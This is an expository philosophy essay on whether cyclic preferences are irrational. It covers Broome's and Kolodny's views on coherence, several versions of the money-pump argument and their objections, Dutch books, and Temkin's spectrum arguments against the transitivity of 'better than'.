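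The philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject the more general idea that all practical failures are really intellectual failures. In 1993 they argued that weakness of will, compulsion and similar conditions are failures of rationality, but distinctively practical ones. Most theorists had traced these conditions to ignorance, error or inattention, and some had treated them as failures of something other than rationality, such as autonomy. A smoker who judges it better to refuse a cigarette but accepts it anyway may have no false beliefs about smoking and may have made no mistake in reasoning. The failure is that this judgement does not control what the smoker wants and does.

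### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

If practical incoherence is not a kind of false belief, there may be requirements that apply to intentions directly. John Broome has developed the best-known account of this sort. In his 2013 book, as quoted by Verdejo, he says that rationality requires "proper order in your mind". His *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) opens with examples of what rationality requires: people must not have contradictory beliefs or contradictory intentions, must not intend what they believe to be impossible, and must believe what obviously follows from their beliefs. Broome does not need to derive the requirements on intentions from those on beliefs, or the reverse.

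These requirements apply to combinations of attitudes. Nora violates one if she intends to go to the concert, intends to go to dinner, and believes that she cannot do both. The requirement does not specify which of the three she should give up. She could drop either plan, or she could give up the belief if she finds out that the concert ends early enough for her to do both.

Rationality doesn't require Nora to drop her intention to go to dinner just because she intends to go to the concert. If it did, it would also require her to drop her intention to go to the concert because she intends to go to dinner. Since she has both intentions, she would have to drop both and stay at home, which is absurd.

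The simpler version also requires people to intend the means to foolish plans. Suppose Nora intends to spend her savings on lottery tickets and knows that she must go to the bank first. The simpler version would require her to intend to go to the bank. Broome's version requires only that she not hold the plan and the belief while failing to intend to go, and she can comply by giving up the plan. If she has promised her friend that she will come on Friday, the promise may well settle which evening to give up, but that is a matter of her reasons, not of coherence.

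Broome's account doesn't explain why these particular combinations are incoherent. Alex Worsnip proposes an answer in his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*. He holds that attitudes are jointly incoherent if part of having them is being disposed to give up at least one when you see clearly that you have them all. Someone who notices that they believe both that the job starts in March and that it doesn't will normally give up one of those beliefs. If they felt no pressure to do so, we would doubt that they really believed both. The same is true of Nora's two plans for Friday, but not of her desires. She can see clearly that she wants both to go to Toronto and to stay in Leeds, and still go on wanting both.

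Worsnip's account explains why intentions resemble beliefs in this respect without supposing that they are beliefs. We can also use it to examine other attitudes, including preferences, although it can be hard to tell whether someone who keeps a set of attitudes has seen them clearly or just hasn't thought about them long enough.

### Is coherence worth having for its own sake?

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that people have any reason to be coherent as such. Raz argues that someone who has a worthwhile end but neglects the means to it is failing to respond properly to their reasons for pursuing that end, so there is no need for a separate requirement that ends and means match.

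Kolodny makes a similar argument about beliefs. Whenever two beliefs contradict each other, the evidence fails to support at least one. A person who believed only what the evidence supported would never hold both, so we can explain the mistake without a rule of consistency. Kolodny does not deny that there are facts about what coherence demands, and Verdejo quotes his remark that rationality requires "whatever is necessary for coherence". But Kolodny questions whether we ever have reason to adopt an attitude because it would make us more coherent.

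Ties make this argument harder to apply to intentions. If the concert and the dinner are equally good, Nora has sufficient reason for each plan, and the sceptic cannot say that one of them was a bad idea from the start. But the sceptic can reply that Nora's reasons change once she has made one plan. If she is set on the concert, planning the dinner as well will only lead to wasted shopping and a disappointed friend. These consequences give her a good reason not to form the second plan.

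Both sides agree that in ordinary cases Nora should drop one of her plans, so they disagree only about cases in which incoherence does no harm. Suppose that neither the concert nor the dinner needs any preparation, that nobody is expecting Nora, and that on Friday she will certainly do one or the other. Broome would still find fault with her if she intended to do both, whereas Kolodny would say that she has no reason to change. It is hard to have firm intuitions about such a case, because an intention that affects nothing before Friday barely counts as a plan. But the dispute matters for cyclic preferences, because a sceptic will ask what is wrong with them besides the fact that they form a cycle.

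### Where transitivity belongs

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn Broome's account into a formal model, and ask whether reasoning can give people transitive preferences, consistent beliefs and intentions that follow their judgements about what they ought to do. This treats transitivity as one more requirement of coherence. The simplest argument for doing so, which Edward sets out, has two premises:

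1. If it would be inconsistent to have cyclic preferences, it would be irrational to have them.
2. It would be inconsistent to have cyclic preferences.

Savage's comparison between his cyclic preferences and his contradictory beliefs supports the second premise. He added that it was not hard to reverse one of the preferences, and that when he looked at all three side by side, at least one no longer seemed to be a preference. Williams noticed a similar weakening in conflicting beliefs, and Worsnip takes this kind of reaction to be a sign of incoherence.

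But Savage was describing his own reaction, and other people react differently. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whom Edward quotes, describes a cycle among her own preferences for three flats and defends it. Either she has missed something that Savage saw, or they mean different attitudes by "preference". Whether the second premise is true depends on which attitude we mean, as Nora's preferences among three jobs show. Suppose again that Nora prefers Toronto to London, London to Leeds, and Leeds to Toronto.

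If Nora's preferences are judgements about which job is better, Savage's comparison fits well. She believes that Toronto is better than London, that London is better than Leeds, and that Leeds is better than Toronto. If "better than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply that Toronto is better than Leeds, which is inconsistent with the third. At least one of the three is then false, so her incoherence is theoretical, even though the beliefs are about what to do. If "better than" is not transitive, all three could be true.

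Even with that premise, a cycle of judgements is a milder inconsistency than a plain contradiction. Suppose Nora's evidence makes each of these rankings equally likely to be correct:

- Toronto, London, Leeds
- London, Leeds, Toronto
- Leeds, Toronto, London

Toronto is above London in the first and third rankings, London is above Leeds in the first and second, and Leeds is above Toronto in the second and third. Each judgement in Nora's cycle therefore has a two-thirds chance of being true, though the three cannot be true together. By contrast, evidence can never make both a claim and its negation more likely than not. Nora could have reached each judgement sensibly and discovered the problem only when she put them together.

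She could also break transitivity without having a cycle, by judging Toronto better than London and London better than Leeds while having no view about Toronto and Leeds. She has then only failed to draw a conclusion, and she can fix this by reasoning from the judgements she already has. If she has a cycle, concluding that Toronto is better than Leeds is not enough, because this contradicts her existing judgement that Leeds is better than Toronto, and she still has to give up at least one judgement.

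If preferences are instead desires, then when Nora says she prefers one job to another, she means only that it attracts her more in some respect. The quality of the work draws her to Toronto over London and to London over Leeds, while the chance to be near her father draws her to Leeds over Toronto. Transitivity does not apply across these three comparisons, because they do not all compare the jobs in the same respect. The cycle is no more puzzling than one car being faster than a second, the second being faster than a third, and the third being cheaper than the first.

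Transitivity would still apply within each respect if she is comparing the jobs on a single scale. If she thought the work was better in Toronto than in London, better in London than in Leeds, and better in Leeds than in Toronto, she would probably be mistaken about the work. The mistake would again be in her judgement, and her desires would reflect it. Williams's and Marino's arguments about conflicting desires therefore do not support cyclic preferences in the sense that decision theorists discuss.

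**Preferences as policies.** Nora's preferences might also be settled policies about what to choose. These need not rest on any belief that one job is better. She could have found every pair too hard to compare, picked one job from each, and then resolved to stick to her picks:

- If she can have Toronto or London, she will not take London.
- If she can have London or Leeds, she will not take Leeds.
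- If she can have Leeds or Toronto, she will not take Toronto.

She can follow any of these policies when only the two jobs it covers are on offer. But if all three are on offer, her policies rule out every job. As with the concert and the dinner, she has made plans that she cannot carry out together. On this reading, a ban on cycles is a practical requirement. Like Broome's other requirements, it requires her to give up at least one of the policies but doesn't specify which.

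The requirement applies to Nora's policies, not to each choice she makes. If she had only picked arbitrarily between jobs she could not rank, her picks could form a cycle without being incoherent, because she would have had no policy for the last pick to violate. A habit, such as always taking the first job on a list, doesn't count as a policy either unless she has adopted it as her plan.

A cyclic policy might even be harmless if the person will never face all the options together. Edward describes a princess who must marry one of three neighbouring princes and knows that she will have to choose between only two of them. She decides to take whichever would be more likely to beat the other in a boxing match. The first prince has won all ten of his fights against the second, the second has won all ten of his against the third, and the third has won all ten of his against the first. Her policy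 is cyclic, but it will give her an answer for any two princes. Edward accepts that her preferences are rational, given her way of choosing.

Nora could try to make her policies more like the princess's by restricting them to choices between two jobs and adding a separate rule for when she has all three offers, such as taking London. Her plans would then be consistent, but they wouldn't amount to a single ranking of the jobs, since she would take London from the full set but turn it down if Toronto were the only alternative. The new rule also wouldn't protect her if the offers came one after another and she could keep exchanging one job for another, because she would then face only two jobs at a time. She would always know what to do, but following her policies could take her from Leeds to London, then to Toronto, and back to Leeds, with a fee for each exchange.

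## Does the money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

In Davidson and colleagues' story, the department head who offered Mr. S. three jobs could make money from his cyclic preferences. Mr. S. has the assistant professorship but prefers the associate professorship, so he pays $25 to switch. He then pays another $25 for the full professorship, which he prefers to the associate professorship. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, so the department head can charge him to switch again. If he pays a third $25, he has the job he started with and $75 less.

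Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, and the name "money pump" dates from 1965. Their main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot choose any job without preferring another, and they may have meant the story only to illustrate this. Later philosophers have treated it as an argument in its own right, with these premises:

- Mr. S. will pay at least a little for a job he prefers.
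- He decides on each trade by itself, without thinking about the next.
- His preferences stay the same throughout.
- If someone's preferences lead them to pay for what they could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational.

Mr. S. could avoid the money pump by refusing to pay anything, but it would be odd to prefer one job to another and not give up even a cent to get the one he prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds that if the smallest coin is too much, he could accept a small chance of losing one. The fee could also be something else he would rather keep, such as a minute of his time. He could also avoid the pump by changing his mind about the jobs halfway through, but then he would no longer have the preferences that the argument is about.

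### The foresight objection

The premise that Mr. S. decides on each trade by itself is much weaker. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees what is coming can stop the pump by refusing to trade. Suppose that Mr. S. starts as a full professor this time, and that the department head announces all three offers in advance. Mr. S. will be able to trade the full professorship for the assistant professorship, then the assistant professorship for the associate professorship, and finally pay $25 to trade the associate professorship for the full professorship.

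Mr. S. can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last trade, which game theorists call backward induction. If he became an associate professor, he would pay the $25 to be a full professor again. So accepting the associate professorship would leave him a full professor with $25 less. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he would refuse. He can therefore safely become an assistant professor, which he prefers to his present job. He makes that trade for free, turns down the next, and pays nothing.

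The department head could still exploit him by keeping the later offers secret, but this would prove little, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in money-pump arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. A convincing pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance.

### Paying at the start

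Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a pump of this kind in 2020, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. Mr. S. again starts as a full professor. The department head will make up to three offers, in this order, and will stop as soon as Mr. S. accepts one:

1. Pay $25 and stay a full professor.
2. Become an associate professor.
3. Become an assistant professor.

If Mr. S. refuses all three, he stays a full professor and keeps his $25.

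At the last offer, he would choose the assistant professorship over the full professorship. So when he considers the associate professorship, he knows that refusing it would make him an assistant professor. He prefers to be an associate professor, so he would accept. At the start, he therefore knows that refusing to pay would make him an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor, even at a cost of $25, so he pays.

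Let A be the full professorship, B the associate professorship, C the assistant professorship, and A⁻ the full professorship minus $25. His preferences are A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. At the end he would choose C over A, so the middle choice is between B and C. He would choose B there, so the opening choice is between A⁻ and B. He prefers A⁻, so looking ahead leads him to pay the $25.

The same method works for a cycle of any length, with one more offer for each extra option. It can also produce a large loss. Suppose that the opening fee is one penny and that a difference of a penny never changes Mr. S.'s preferences among the jobs, however much he has already paid. The department head can then add an earlier offer to make him an assistant professor for two pennies. Mr. S. would accept, because he prefers that to being a full professor for one penny. Before that offer, the department head can add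 one of the associate professorship for three pennies, and before that, one to let him stay a full professor for four pennies. With enough offers, Mr. S. would begin by paying more than a million dollars to keep his job.

One objection is that Mr. S. does nothing wrong when he pays. He cannot make his later self refuse the other jobs, so he has no way to keep the full professorship for free, and paying is his best available option. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given Mr. S.'s preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because only their cyclic structure prevents Mr. S. from keeping a job he already has.

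### Can Mr. S. trust his later choices?

Backward induction requires people to predict what they would do in situations they would reach only by making a mistake. This was a problem for an earlier pump that Rabinowicz proposed, in which the exploiter makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the agent refuses. The agent should accept every time, and so ends up paying. But to work this out, the agent has to consider what would happen after a refusal, and someone who had just refused an offer they should have accepted might not expect to choose well next time.

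Rabinowicz replied that one isolated mistake need not shake a person's confidence. Dougherty answers in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that for some people one mistake would be enough. The method also requires predicting what the agent would do after two wrong refusals, by which point even a fairly confident person might suspect a pattern.

The Upfront Money Pump needs a weaker assumption: as long as Mr. S. has made no irrational choice, he is rational and trusts himself to remain so. Suppose he could reach the last offer without choosing irrationally. He would take the assistant professorship there, and would have known this when he refused to be an associate professor. His refusal would then have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So he can reach the last offer only by choosing irrationally.

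If he could rationally refuse to pay at the start, his next refusal would have to be the mistake, so he would accept the associate professorship instead. But he would have foreseen this at the start, and he prefers paying $25 to being an associate professor, so refusing to pay is also irrational. This proof answers the worry about past mistakes, but it still assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what remains possible afterwards.

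Dougherty avoids backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each, and an ice-cream seller will offer her three swaps, whatever she decides about the others. For a fee each time, she can swap vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. The table shows what she would end up with.

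| Later swaps | If she makes the first swap | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Only strawberry for chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Only chocolate for vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, minus the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Makes neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, minus the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

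In every row, if she makes the first swap, she gains a pint of strawberry and gives up a pint of vanilla and the fee. She prefers this to not swapping, so she should make the swap whatever she will do later. The same reasoning applies to the other two swaps. If she makes all three, she ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money.

The argument doesn't require Jones to trust herself, but it does make two other assumptions. First, her preference between two flavours must stay the same however much ice cream she has. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who has a cycle among single pints but ranks larger collections consistently, or to Mr. S., who can have only one job. Second, her choices must not influence one another. If refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and refuse. Dougherty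 therefore offers his argument as a complement to Rabinowicz's.

Jones's situation resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Philosophers do not usually conclude that the players are irrational. Brian Hedden uses this comparison to defend people whose series of choices leaves them worse off, likening a person at different times to different players. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. Jones wants the same things throughout, so she does not have this excuse for failing to coordinate her choices.

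### Sticking to a plan and remembering the past

Mr. S. would keep both his job and his money if he decided at the start to refuse every offer, and then did so. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called "resolute choice". But it is difficult to explain why Mr. S. would still refuse the last offer, even though he would rather be an assistant professor.

Perhaps Mr. S. should refuse the last offer even though he would prefer to accept it. David Gauthier argued that following such a plan can be rational because the person does better than if they had never adopted it. Mr. S. is better off as a full professor than he would have been if he had paid $25. But at the last offer, the alternative is the assistant professorship, which he prefers. If his preference takes account of everything he cares about, it is hard to see what he could achieve by keeping to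 the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* attributes this reply to Bratman, even though plans are central to Bratman's account of intention.

McClennen also suggested that adopting a plan could change a person's preferences. If Mr. S. came to prefer the full professorship to both other jobs, he would have no trouble refusing them, but he would avoid the pump only by giving up the cyclic preferences that the argument criticizes. People in experiments do not let others pump them repeatedly, and Gustafsson similarly thinks this may only mean that they revise their preferences when they notice what is happening.

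Being able to bind himself in advance to refuse would not help Mr. S. either. The original series of offers does not include that option, and even if the department head allowed it, he could charge more for it than for the opening offer.

A better reply is that Mr. S. may care about how he came to have a job. He might find it humiliating to be a full professor after paying $25 to keep a post that was already his. He could prefer the associate professorship to that, while still preferring a full professorship at the same cost in other circumstances. He would then refuse to pay at the start, accept the associate professorship, and lose no money, even though his preferences among the three jobs would still be cyclic.

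Gustafsson answers that if any difference in history could make two outcomes distinct, no choices would violate transitivity. Someone could always say that the job they took on Tuesday was a different option from the job they turned down on Monday. He therefore allows only distinctions that it is rational to care about, and he thinks whether someone has been pumped is not one of them. If Mr. S. knows at the start that he will not keep his post for free, he should treat it as already lost and compare only what he can still have.

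This reply is less convincing than the rest of the argument. People may reasonably care about some facts of the past. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat for two children and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. After the toss, she prefers to give the treat to the winner, though without the toss she would have been indifferent about which child got it. Gustafsson accepts her preference because giving the treat fairly is a different outcome from giving it unfairly. But Mr. S. could say that being exploited is also a different outcome from not being exploited, and many people do mind being exploited. To rule this out, Gustafsson has to make a substantive claim about what people may care about, which he acknowledges departs from a purely formal theory.

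In 2017, the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, a rule that people should avoid, if they can, any option that might lead to a result they would not choose from everything available. Mr. S. would not choose the full professorship minus $25 from the whole list, because the list includes the same job without the fee. Under this rule, he should therefore refuse to pay. Gustafsson objects that the rule still conflicts with the proof that refusing is irrational, and he describes a pump that works on someone who follows it.

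Suppose Mr. S. is about to draw one of the three jobs by lot, each with a one-third chance. After the draw, the department head will offer to swap the job he drew for the one he prefers to it, for $50. Mr. S. knows that he will accept the swap whichever job he draws, so he can expect an equal chance of each job, minus $50. Before the draw, the department head offers to cancel the later swap for $25. If Mr. S. pays, he has the same chances and loses less money. He would not choose either result from the full list of options, since it includes the draw for free, so Ahmed's rule gives him no reason to avoid one rather than the other.

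### Violations without a cycle

The Upfront Money Pump does not work in the milder version of Mr. S.'s case, where he is indifferent between the full and assistant professorships, because he would no longer have to accept the assistant professorship at the last offer.

A small fee can turn his preferences into a strict cycle. If the full professorship came with a $25 fee, he should prefer the assistant professorship, since he was indifferent between the two without the fee. But he would still prefer the full professorship, even with the fee, to the associate professorship. The department head can then pump him.

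This method assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Anyone who thinks this is rational will reject the step from indifference to strict preference. In a 2010 paper, Gustafsson therefore replaced the small fee with a choice between gambles.

Take Gustafsson's coffee drinker again, but without the concern for health. The drinker still prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three. Now suppose that a spinner will stop on red, white or blue, and that the drinker can have one of three tickets:

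| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Y | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Z | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Ticket X gives a better cup than Y if the spinner stops on red, and an equally good one otherwise. Ticket Y gives a better cup than Z on blue, and Z gives a better cup than X on white, with no difference on the other colours. Gustafsson assumes that it is rational to prefer a gamble that might turn out better and cannot turn out worse. On this assumption, the drinker should prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which makes the drinker vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump.

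If the three colours are equally likely, each ticket gives the same chance of one, two or three lumps, so the drinker might be indifferent between the tickets. But the drinker would then be indifferent between X and Y despite knowing that X might turn out better and could not turn out worse. This gives us good reason to doubt that the drinker's preferences are rational, even before anyone offers a trade.

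Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle for this purpose and calls the extension "by no means invalid" but restricted in scope. One of his objections is that the relevant probabilities are the agent's own. If the drinker is certain that the spinner will not stop on red, X and Y are equally good and the cycle breaks.

His more serious objection is that people may value the same thing differently depending on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber who is indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 m) and Monte Rosa (4,633 m), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m), but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. The climber does not know how fit they will be in a year. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape and equally dreadful if the climber is in poor shape, so the climber will prefer one to another only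 if moderately fit. Gambles that depend on the climber's fitness then produce only one of the three strict preferences needed for a cycle.

A theorist could use a coloured spinner instead, but Mongin replies that the climber's fitness would still be uncertain whatever colour came up. A defender of the extension might describe each climb more fully, so that climbing Mont Blanc when moderately fit is a different outcome from climbing it when very fit. The theorist could then use the spinner to set up gambles among the three climbs with the climber's fitness held fixed. This seems a reasonable answer where such gambles are possible, but the defender has to give up the claim that any triple of intransitive preferences can be turned into a pump as it stands. It is still easier to construct a pump for the coffee drinker, whose taste doesn't depend on the colour of the spinner.

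### Why should a loss show irrationality?

Plenty of attitudes cost people money without being irrational. For example, a careful buyer may overpay for a used car because the seller forged its service record. Cyclic preferences, by contrast, may cost a person nothing, because hardly anyone meets an exploiter who knows their preferences and has the right things to trade.

The case of the car buyer is easier to answer, because more information would have saved the buyer, while Mr. S. already knows every offer and has no false beliefs about the jobs. As for the rarity of exploiters, Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there is no "rational luck": if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. Whether Mr. S. is rational should not depend on who runs his department. The argument therefore does not rely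 on cyclic preferences being likely to do harm.

This is plausible, but anyone who doubts that coherence matters for its own sake is likely to reject it. Niko Kolodny, for example, could accept that Mr. S. has a good reason to revise his preferences when he meets the department head, but deny that he has one before then. The pump shows only what would happen if Mr. S. met an exploiter, so it does not settle this disagreement.

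The premise also has to be fairly narrow, or it would imply that people are irrational simply for preferring more money. Suppose someone offers a person more and more money in an endless series of trades, but will take it all back and charge extra if the person never stops. A person who always prefers more money seems to have a reason to accept each trade, and would then end up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that they cannot be rationally required to accept every trade, because they would foresee the loss and refuse the first. But wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping later. The argument therefore needs a premise that counts paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't count every failure to get the best available result as one.

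A similar question arises about beliefs. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them, and philosophers use such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. They are willing to pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one bet will win, so they pay $1.02 to get a dollar back.

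*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) points out that both arguments judge states of mind by the choices to which they lead. But Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument about bets in the 1920s, saw the loss as a symptom of a deeper fault, which was that the person's choices would depend on how someone presented the options. Brian Skyrms later developed this reading. David Lewis, quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), said that such a person has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". In the example, the person values the two bets at a total of $1.02 when considering them separately but at only $1 when considering them together as a guaranteed dollar, which is a fault even if no bookie ever appears.

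*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* tries to show that the fault lies in the person's beliefs. Someone with the same beliefs who cared only about making money from the transaction in front of them would still lose money. Nothing is wrong with what they want, so the fault must be in their beliefs. Mr. S's beliefs, by contrast, are true, and he draws the right conclusions from them, so any fault must be in his preferences.

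It is less clear that Mr. S. values one thing in two ways. Each of the three swaps in the original story is worth more than $25 to him, but together they return him to the job he started with, so the whole set is worth nothing. He therefore seems to value the same set of swaps at both more than $75 and zero. But we get the larger figure only by adding the values of the separate swaps, and a set is not always worth the sum of what its parts are worth separately. Nora might pay £3 for either of two bus tickets home but refuse to pay £6 for both.

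Mr. S.'s case differs somewhat from this, because he values each swap in light of the job he has by then. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will still say that three improvements in a row need not add up to an improvement overall. Anyone who insists that they must is assuming that preferences are transitive. The comparison with Dutch books explains why exploitability looks like a sign of inconsistency, but it will not persuade someone who rejects transitivity.

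In 2013, Gustafsson proposed a version without trades. Mr. S. has to choose one of the three jobs, and whichever he chooses, he prefers another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not determine what a person prefers when all three options are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice goes mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home because he doesn't want to be a coward. If he can choose any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly.

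Maurice's preferences may not be cyclic, because staying at home out of cowardice is a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. But Levy thinks his point holds even without such a difference, since a person could still use a separate rule for choosing among three options. This is a good reply to the version with a single choice, but a weaker one to the Upfront Money Pump. If Nora foresaw that refusing to pay would lead her to London, she would have only two results to compare, so her rule of taking London from all three jobs would not stop her paying to keep Toronto.

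### Which preferences can a money pump catch?

The argument applies most directly to lasting dispositions to choose, including settled policies. If Mr. S. will reliably take the job he prefers from any two, and cares about nothing else in the series, the department head can exploit him, whether or not he believes that one job is better than another. But a change of mind can produce the same behaviour. Jim's adviser, whose favourite meeting place depends on where she has just taught, might pay on Monday to move a meeting and pay on Tuesday to move it back. Her payments would not show that her preferences were cyclic on either day.

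Arbitrary picks also differ from cyclic preferences. If Nora has a preferential gap between every pair of jobs, she may take each offer in turn and end up paying for the job she started with, but her preferences don't require her to take any of the offers. Gustafsson has another money pump meant to show that gaps are irrational too, but it needs further assumptions about how people should guard against their own later choices.

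Conflicting desires alone do not expose someone to the money pump. Mr. S. wants both prestige and money, but the department head cannot exploit this until Mr. S. decides which matters more in each comparison. Someone who feels strongly drawn to two jobs, but ranks them consistently all things considered, will not pay to trade in a circle.

If preferences are judgements about what is better, the money pump works only on people who act on those judgements. It gives them a practical reason to change their minds, but not evidence that they are mistaken. Nora could not learn from losing money which of her three judgements about the jobs was false, and if "better than" is not transitive, she might pay even though none of them was false.

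## Must "better than" be transitive?

If Nora's cyclic preferences are judgements about which job is better, whether she has made a mistake depends on whether "better than" is transitive. If it is, she has a reason to look for the mistake even if nobody will ever charge her for trading in a circle.

Broome thinks that "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall", and he holds that every comparative is transitive. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, we know without measuring them that Ann is taller than Carl. Being taller means having more height, and amounts of height fall into a single order. If being better means having more goodness, a cycle of better and better jobs is as impossible as a circle of people who are each taller than the next.

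Grammar alone does not make "better than" transitive. San Francisco is further west than London, Tokyo is further west than San Francisco (across the Pacific), and London is further west than Tokyo. A defender of Broome could reply that "further west" here describes the direction of travel between two places and does not compare amounts. If we count degrees west from Greenwich instead, the cycle disappears. This reply is fair, but it means that the argument works only if goodness is an amount that each option has by itself.

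The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that "better than" is transitive. Nebel (2018) reports in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that Temkin allows that the phrase is transitive as a matter of language in one sense. Temkin is interested in another sense, in which one outcome is better than another if we would have most reason to prefer it. Toby Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks that further argument about the word is unlikely to be fruitful, because Temkin can always say that he is offering a new concept that fits our other ideals better. The dispute then depends on whether any examples are strong enough to make us want the new concept.

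### The spectrum argument

Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels have each argued for cycles using a series of experiences that gradually become milder and longer. Nebel sets out a version from Rachels:

- A: one year of excruciating agony.
- B: two years of pain slightly less intense than the pain in A.
- C: four years of pain slightly less intense than the pain in B.
- The series continues in this way, doubling the duration each time, until Z: more than 33 million years of pain as mild as a hangnail.

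The lives that contain these pains are equally long, and we can imagine that the person is unconscious for the rest of the time. To many people, A seems better than B, B seems better than C, and so on down to Z. But Z also seems better than A. The argument has four premises:

1. Trade-offs: if one pain is only slightly less intense than another but lasts much longer, it is worse.
2. Small steps: a finite series of slight reductions in intensity leads from agony to a hangnail.
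3. The two ends: even an extremely long hangnail is better than a year of agony.
4. Transitivity: "better than" is transitive.

The premises about trade-offs, small steps and transitivity together imply that A is better than Z, which contradicts the premise about the two ends. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up at least one of the four premises, and each option has drawbacks.

| Premise given up | What one then has to accept |
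|---|---|
| Trade-offs | At some step, doubling the duration of a pain does not make up for a slight drop in its intensity |
| Small steps | No series of slightly different pains connects agony with a hangnail |
| The two ends | Millions of years of a hangnail are worse than a year of agony |
| Transitivity | Every item in the series is worse than some other item, so none is best |

Handfield thinks that the premise about trade-offs is the weakest, because it has to hold for every neighbouring pair, while the premise about the two ends compares only two very different things. His own series runs from torture through food poisoning, flu, migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting to a mosquito bite, and he doubts that we can be confident about every step.

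A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that the badness of a pain is its badness per year multiplied by the number of years. Z could then be better than A only if a year with a hangnail were less than a 33-millionth as bad as a year of agony. To fall that far in 25 steps, badness per year would have to drop by more than half in at least one step, and at that step a pain lasting twice as long would not be worse. If each step instead reduced badness per year by a fifth, every step would make things worse, but Z would then be more than 100,000 times as bad as A. Rachels and Temkin would reject the assumption that badness can be calculated this way. But even if all 25 differences sound slight, one of them could be large.

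Temkin's own version is harder to answer, because he claims that a mosquito bite is better than two years of torture *no matter how long* the bite lasts. Knutsson (2016) finds a view of this kind plausible and notes that several philosophers have defended it. If it is right, making the steps longer does not help. Suppose that, for any amount of any pain in the series, enough of the next pain would be worse. If "better than" is transitive, we could then start from the torture, choose a long enough period of each pain in turn, and arrive at a mosquito bite that was worse than the torture. Temkin's claim rules this out, so with transitivity the series must contain two neighbouring pains where no amount of the milder one, even a billion years, is worse than some fixed amount of the other. That is hard to believe of two pains that feel nearly the same.

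If "better than" is not transitive, a money pump can exploit someone who always moves to the better of two neighbouring items. Temkin replies that nobody should choose that way, because people who looked only at their immediate options would never stop smoking or study hard. But Handfield points out that Temkin then needs another rule. If the rule is to consider every available item and choose one that is not worse than any other, no item in the cycle qualifies, so the rule gives no reason to avoid even the year of agony.

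### Do the relevant factors change?

Temkin explains the cycle by saying that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration decides which of two pains is worse when they are almost equally intense, but not when one is agony and the other is a hangnail. On the opposing view, each outcome has a value that depends only on its own features, and the better of two outcomes is the one with more value. "Better than" is then transitive, just as "taller than" is. Temkin's alternative, the Essentially Comparative View, is that some outcomes have no such value, or that their value does not settle how they compare with others.

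Temkin applies the same idea to benefits for different people. A review of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a choice between two groups of cancer patients. The smaller group has a slightly more serious form of the disease, so each of its members would gain slightly more from remission. Temkin says it is better for the larger group to recover if the difference in benefit is small enough and the difference in numbers is large enough.

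In other cases, a fact may count against an outcome in one comparison but not in another. Suppose we add to a very happy population some people whose lives are worthwhile but less happy. Someone might say the resulting inequality is no objection, because it arose only from adding people. The same inequality could still be an objection when we compare the enlarged population with one of the same size in which everyone is equally well off. Dancy, in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, notes that Temkin attributes the first claim to Derek Parfit, although Parfit wrote that he accepted the inequality as a bad feature.

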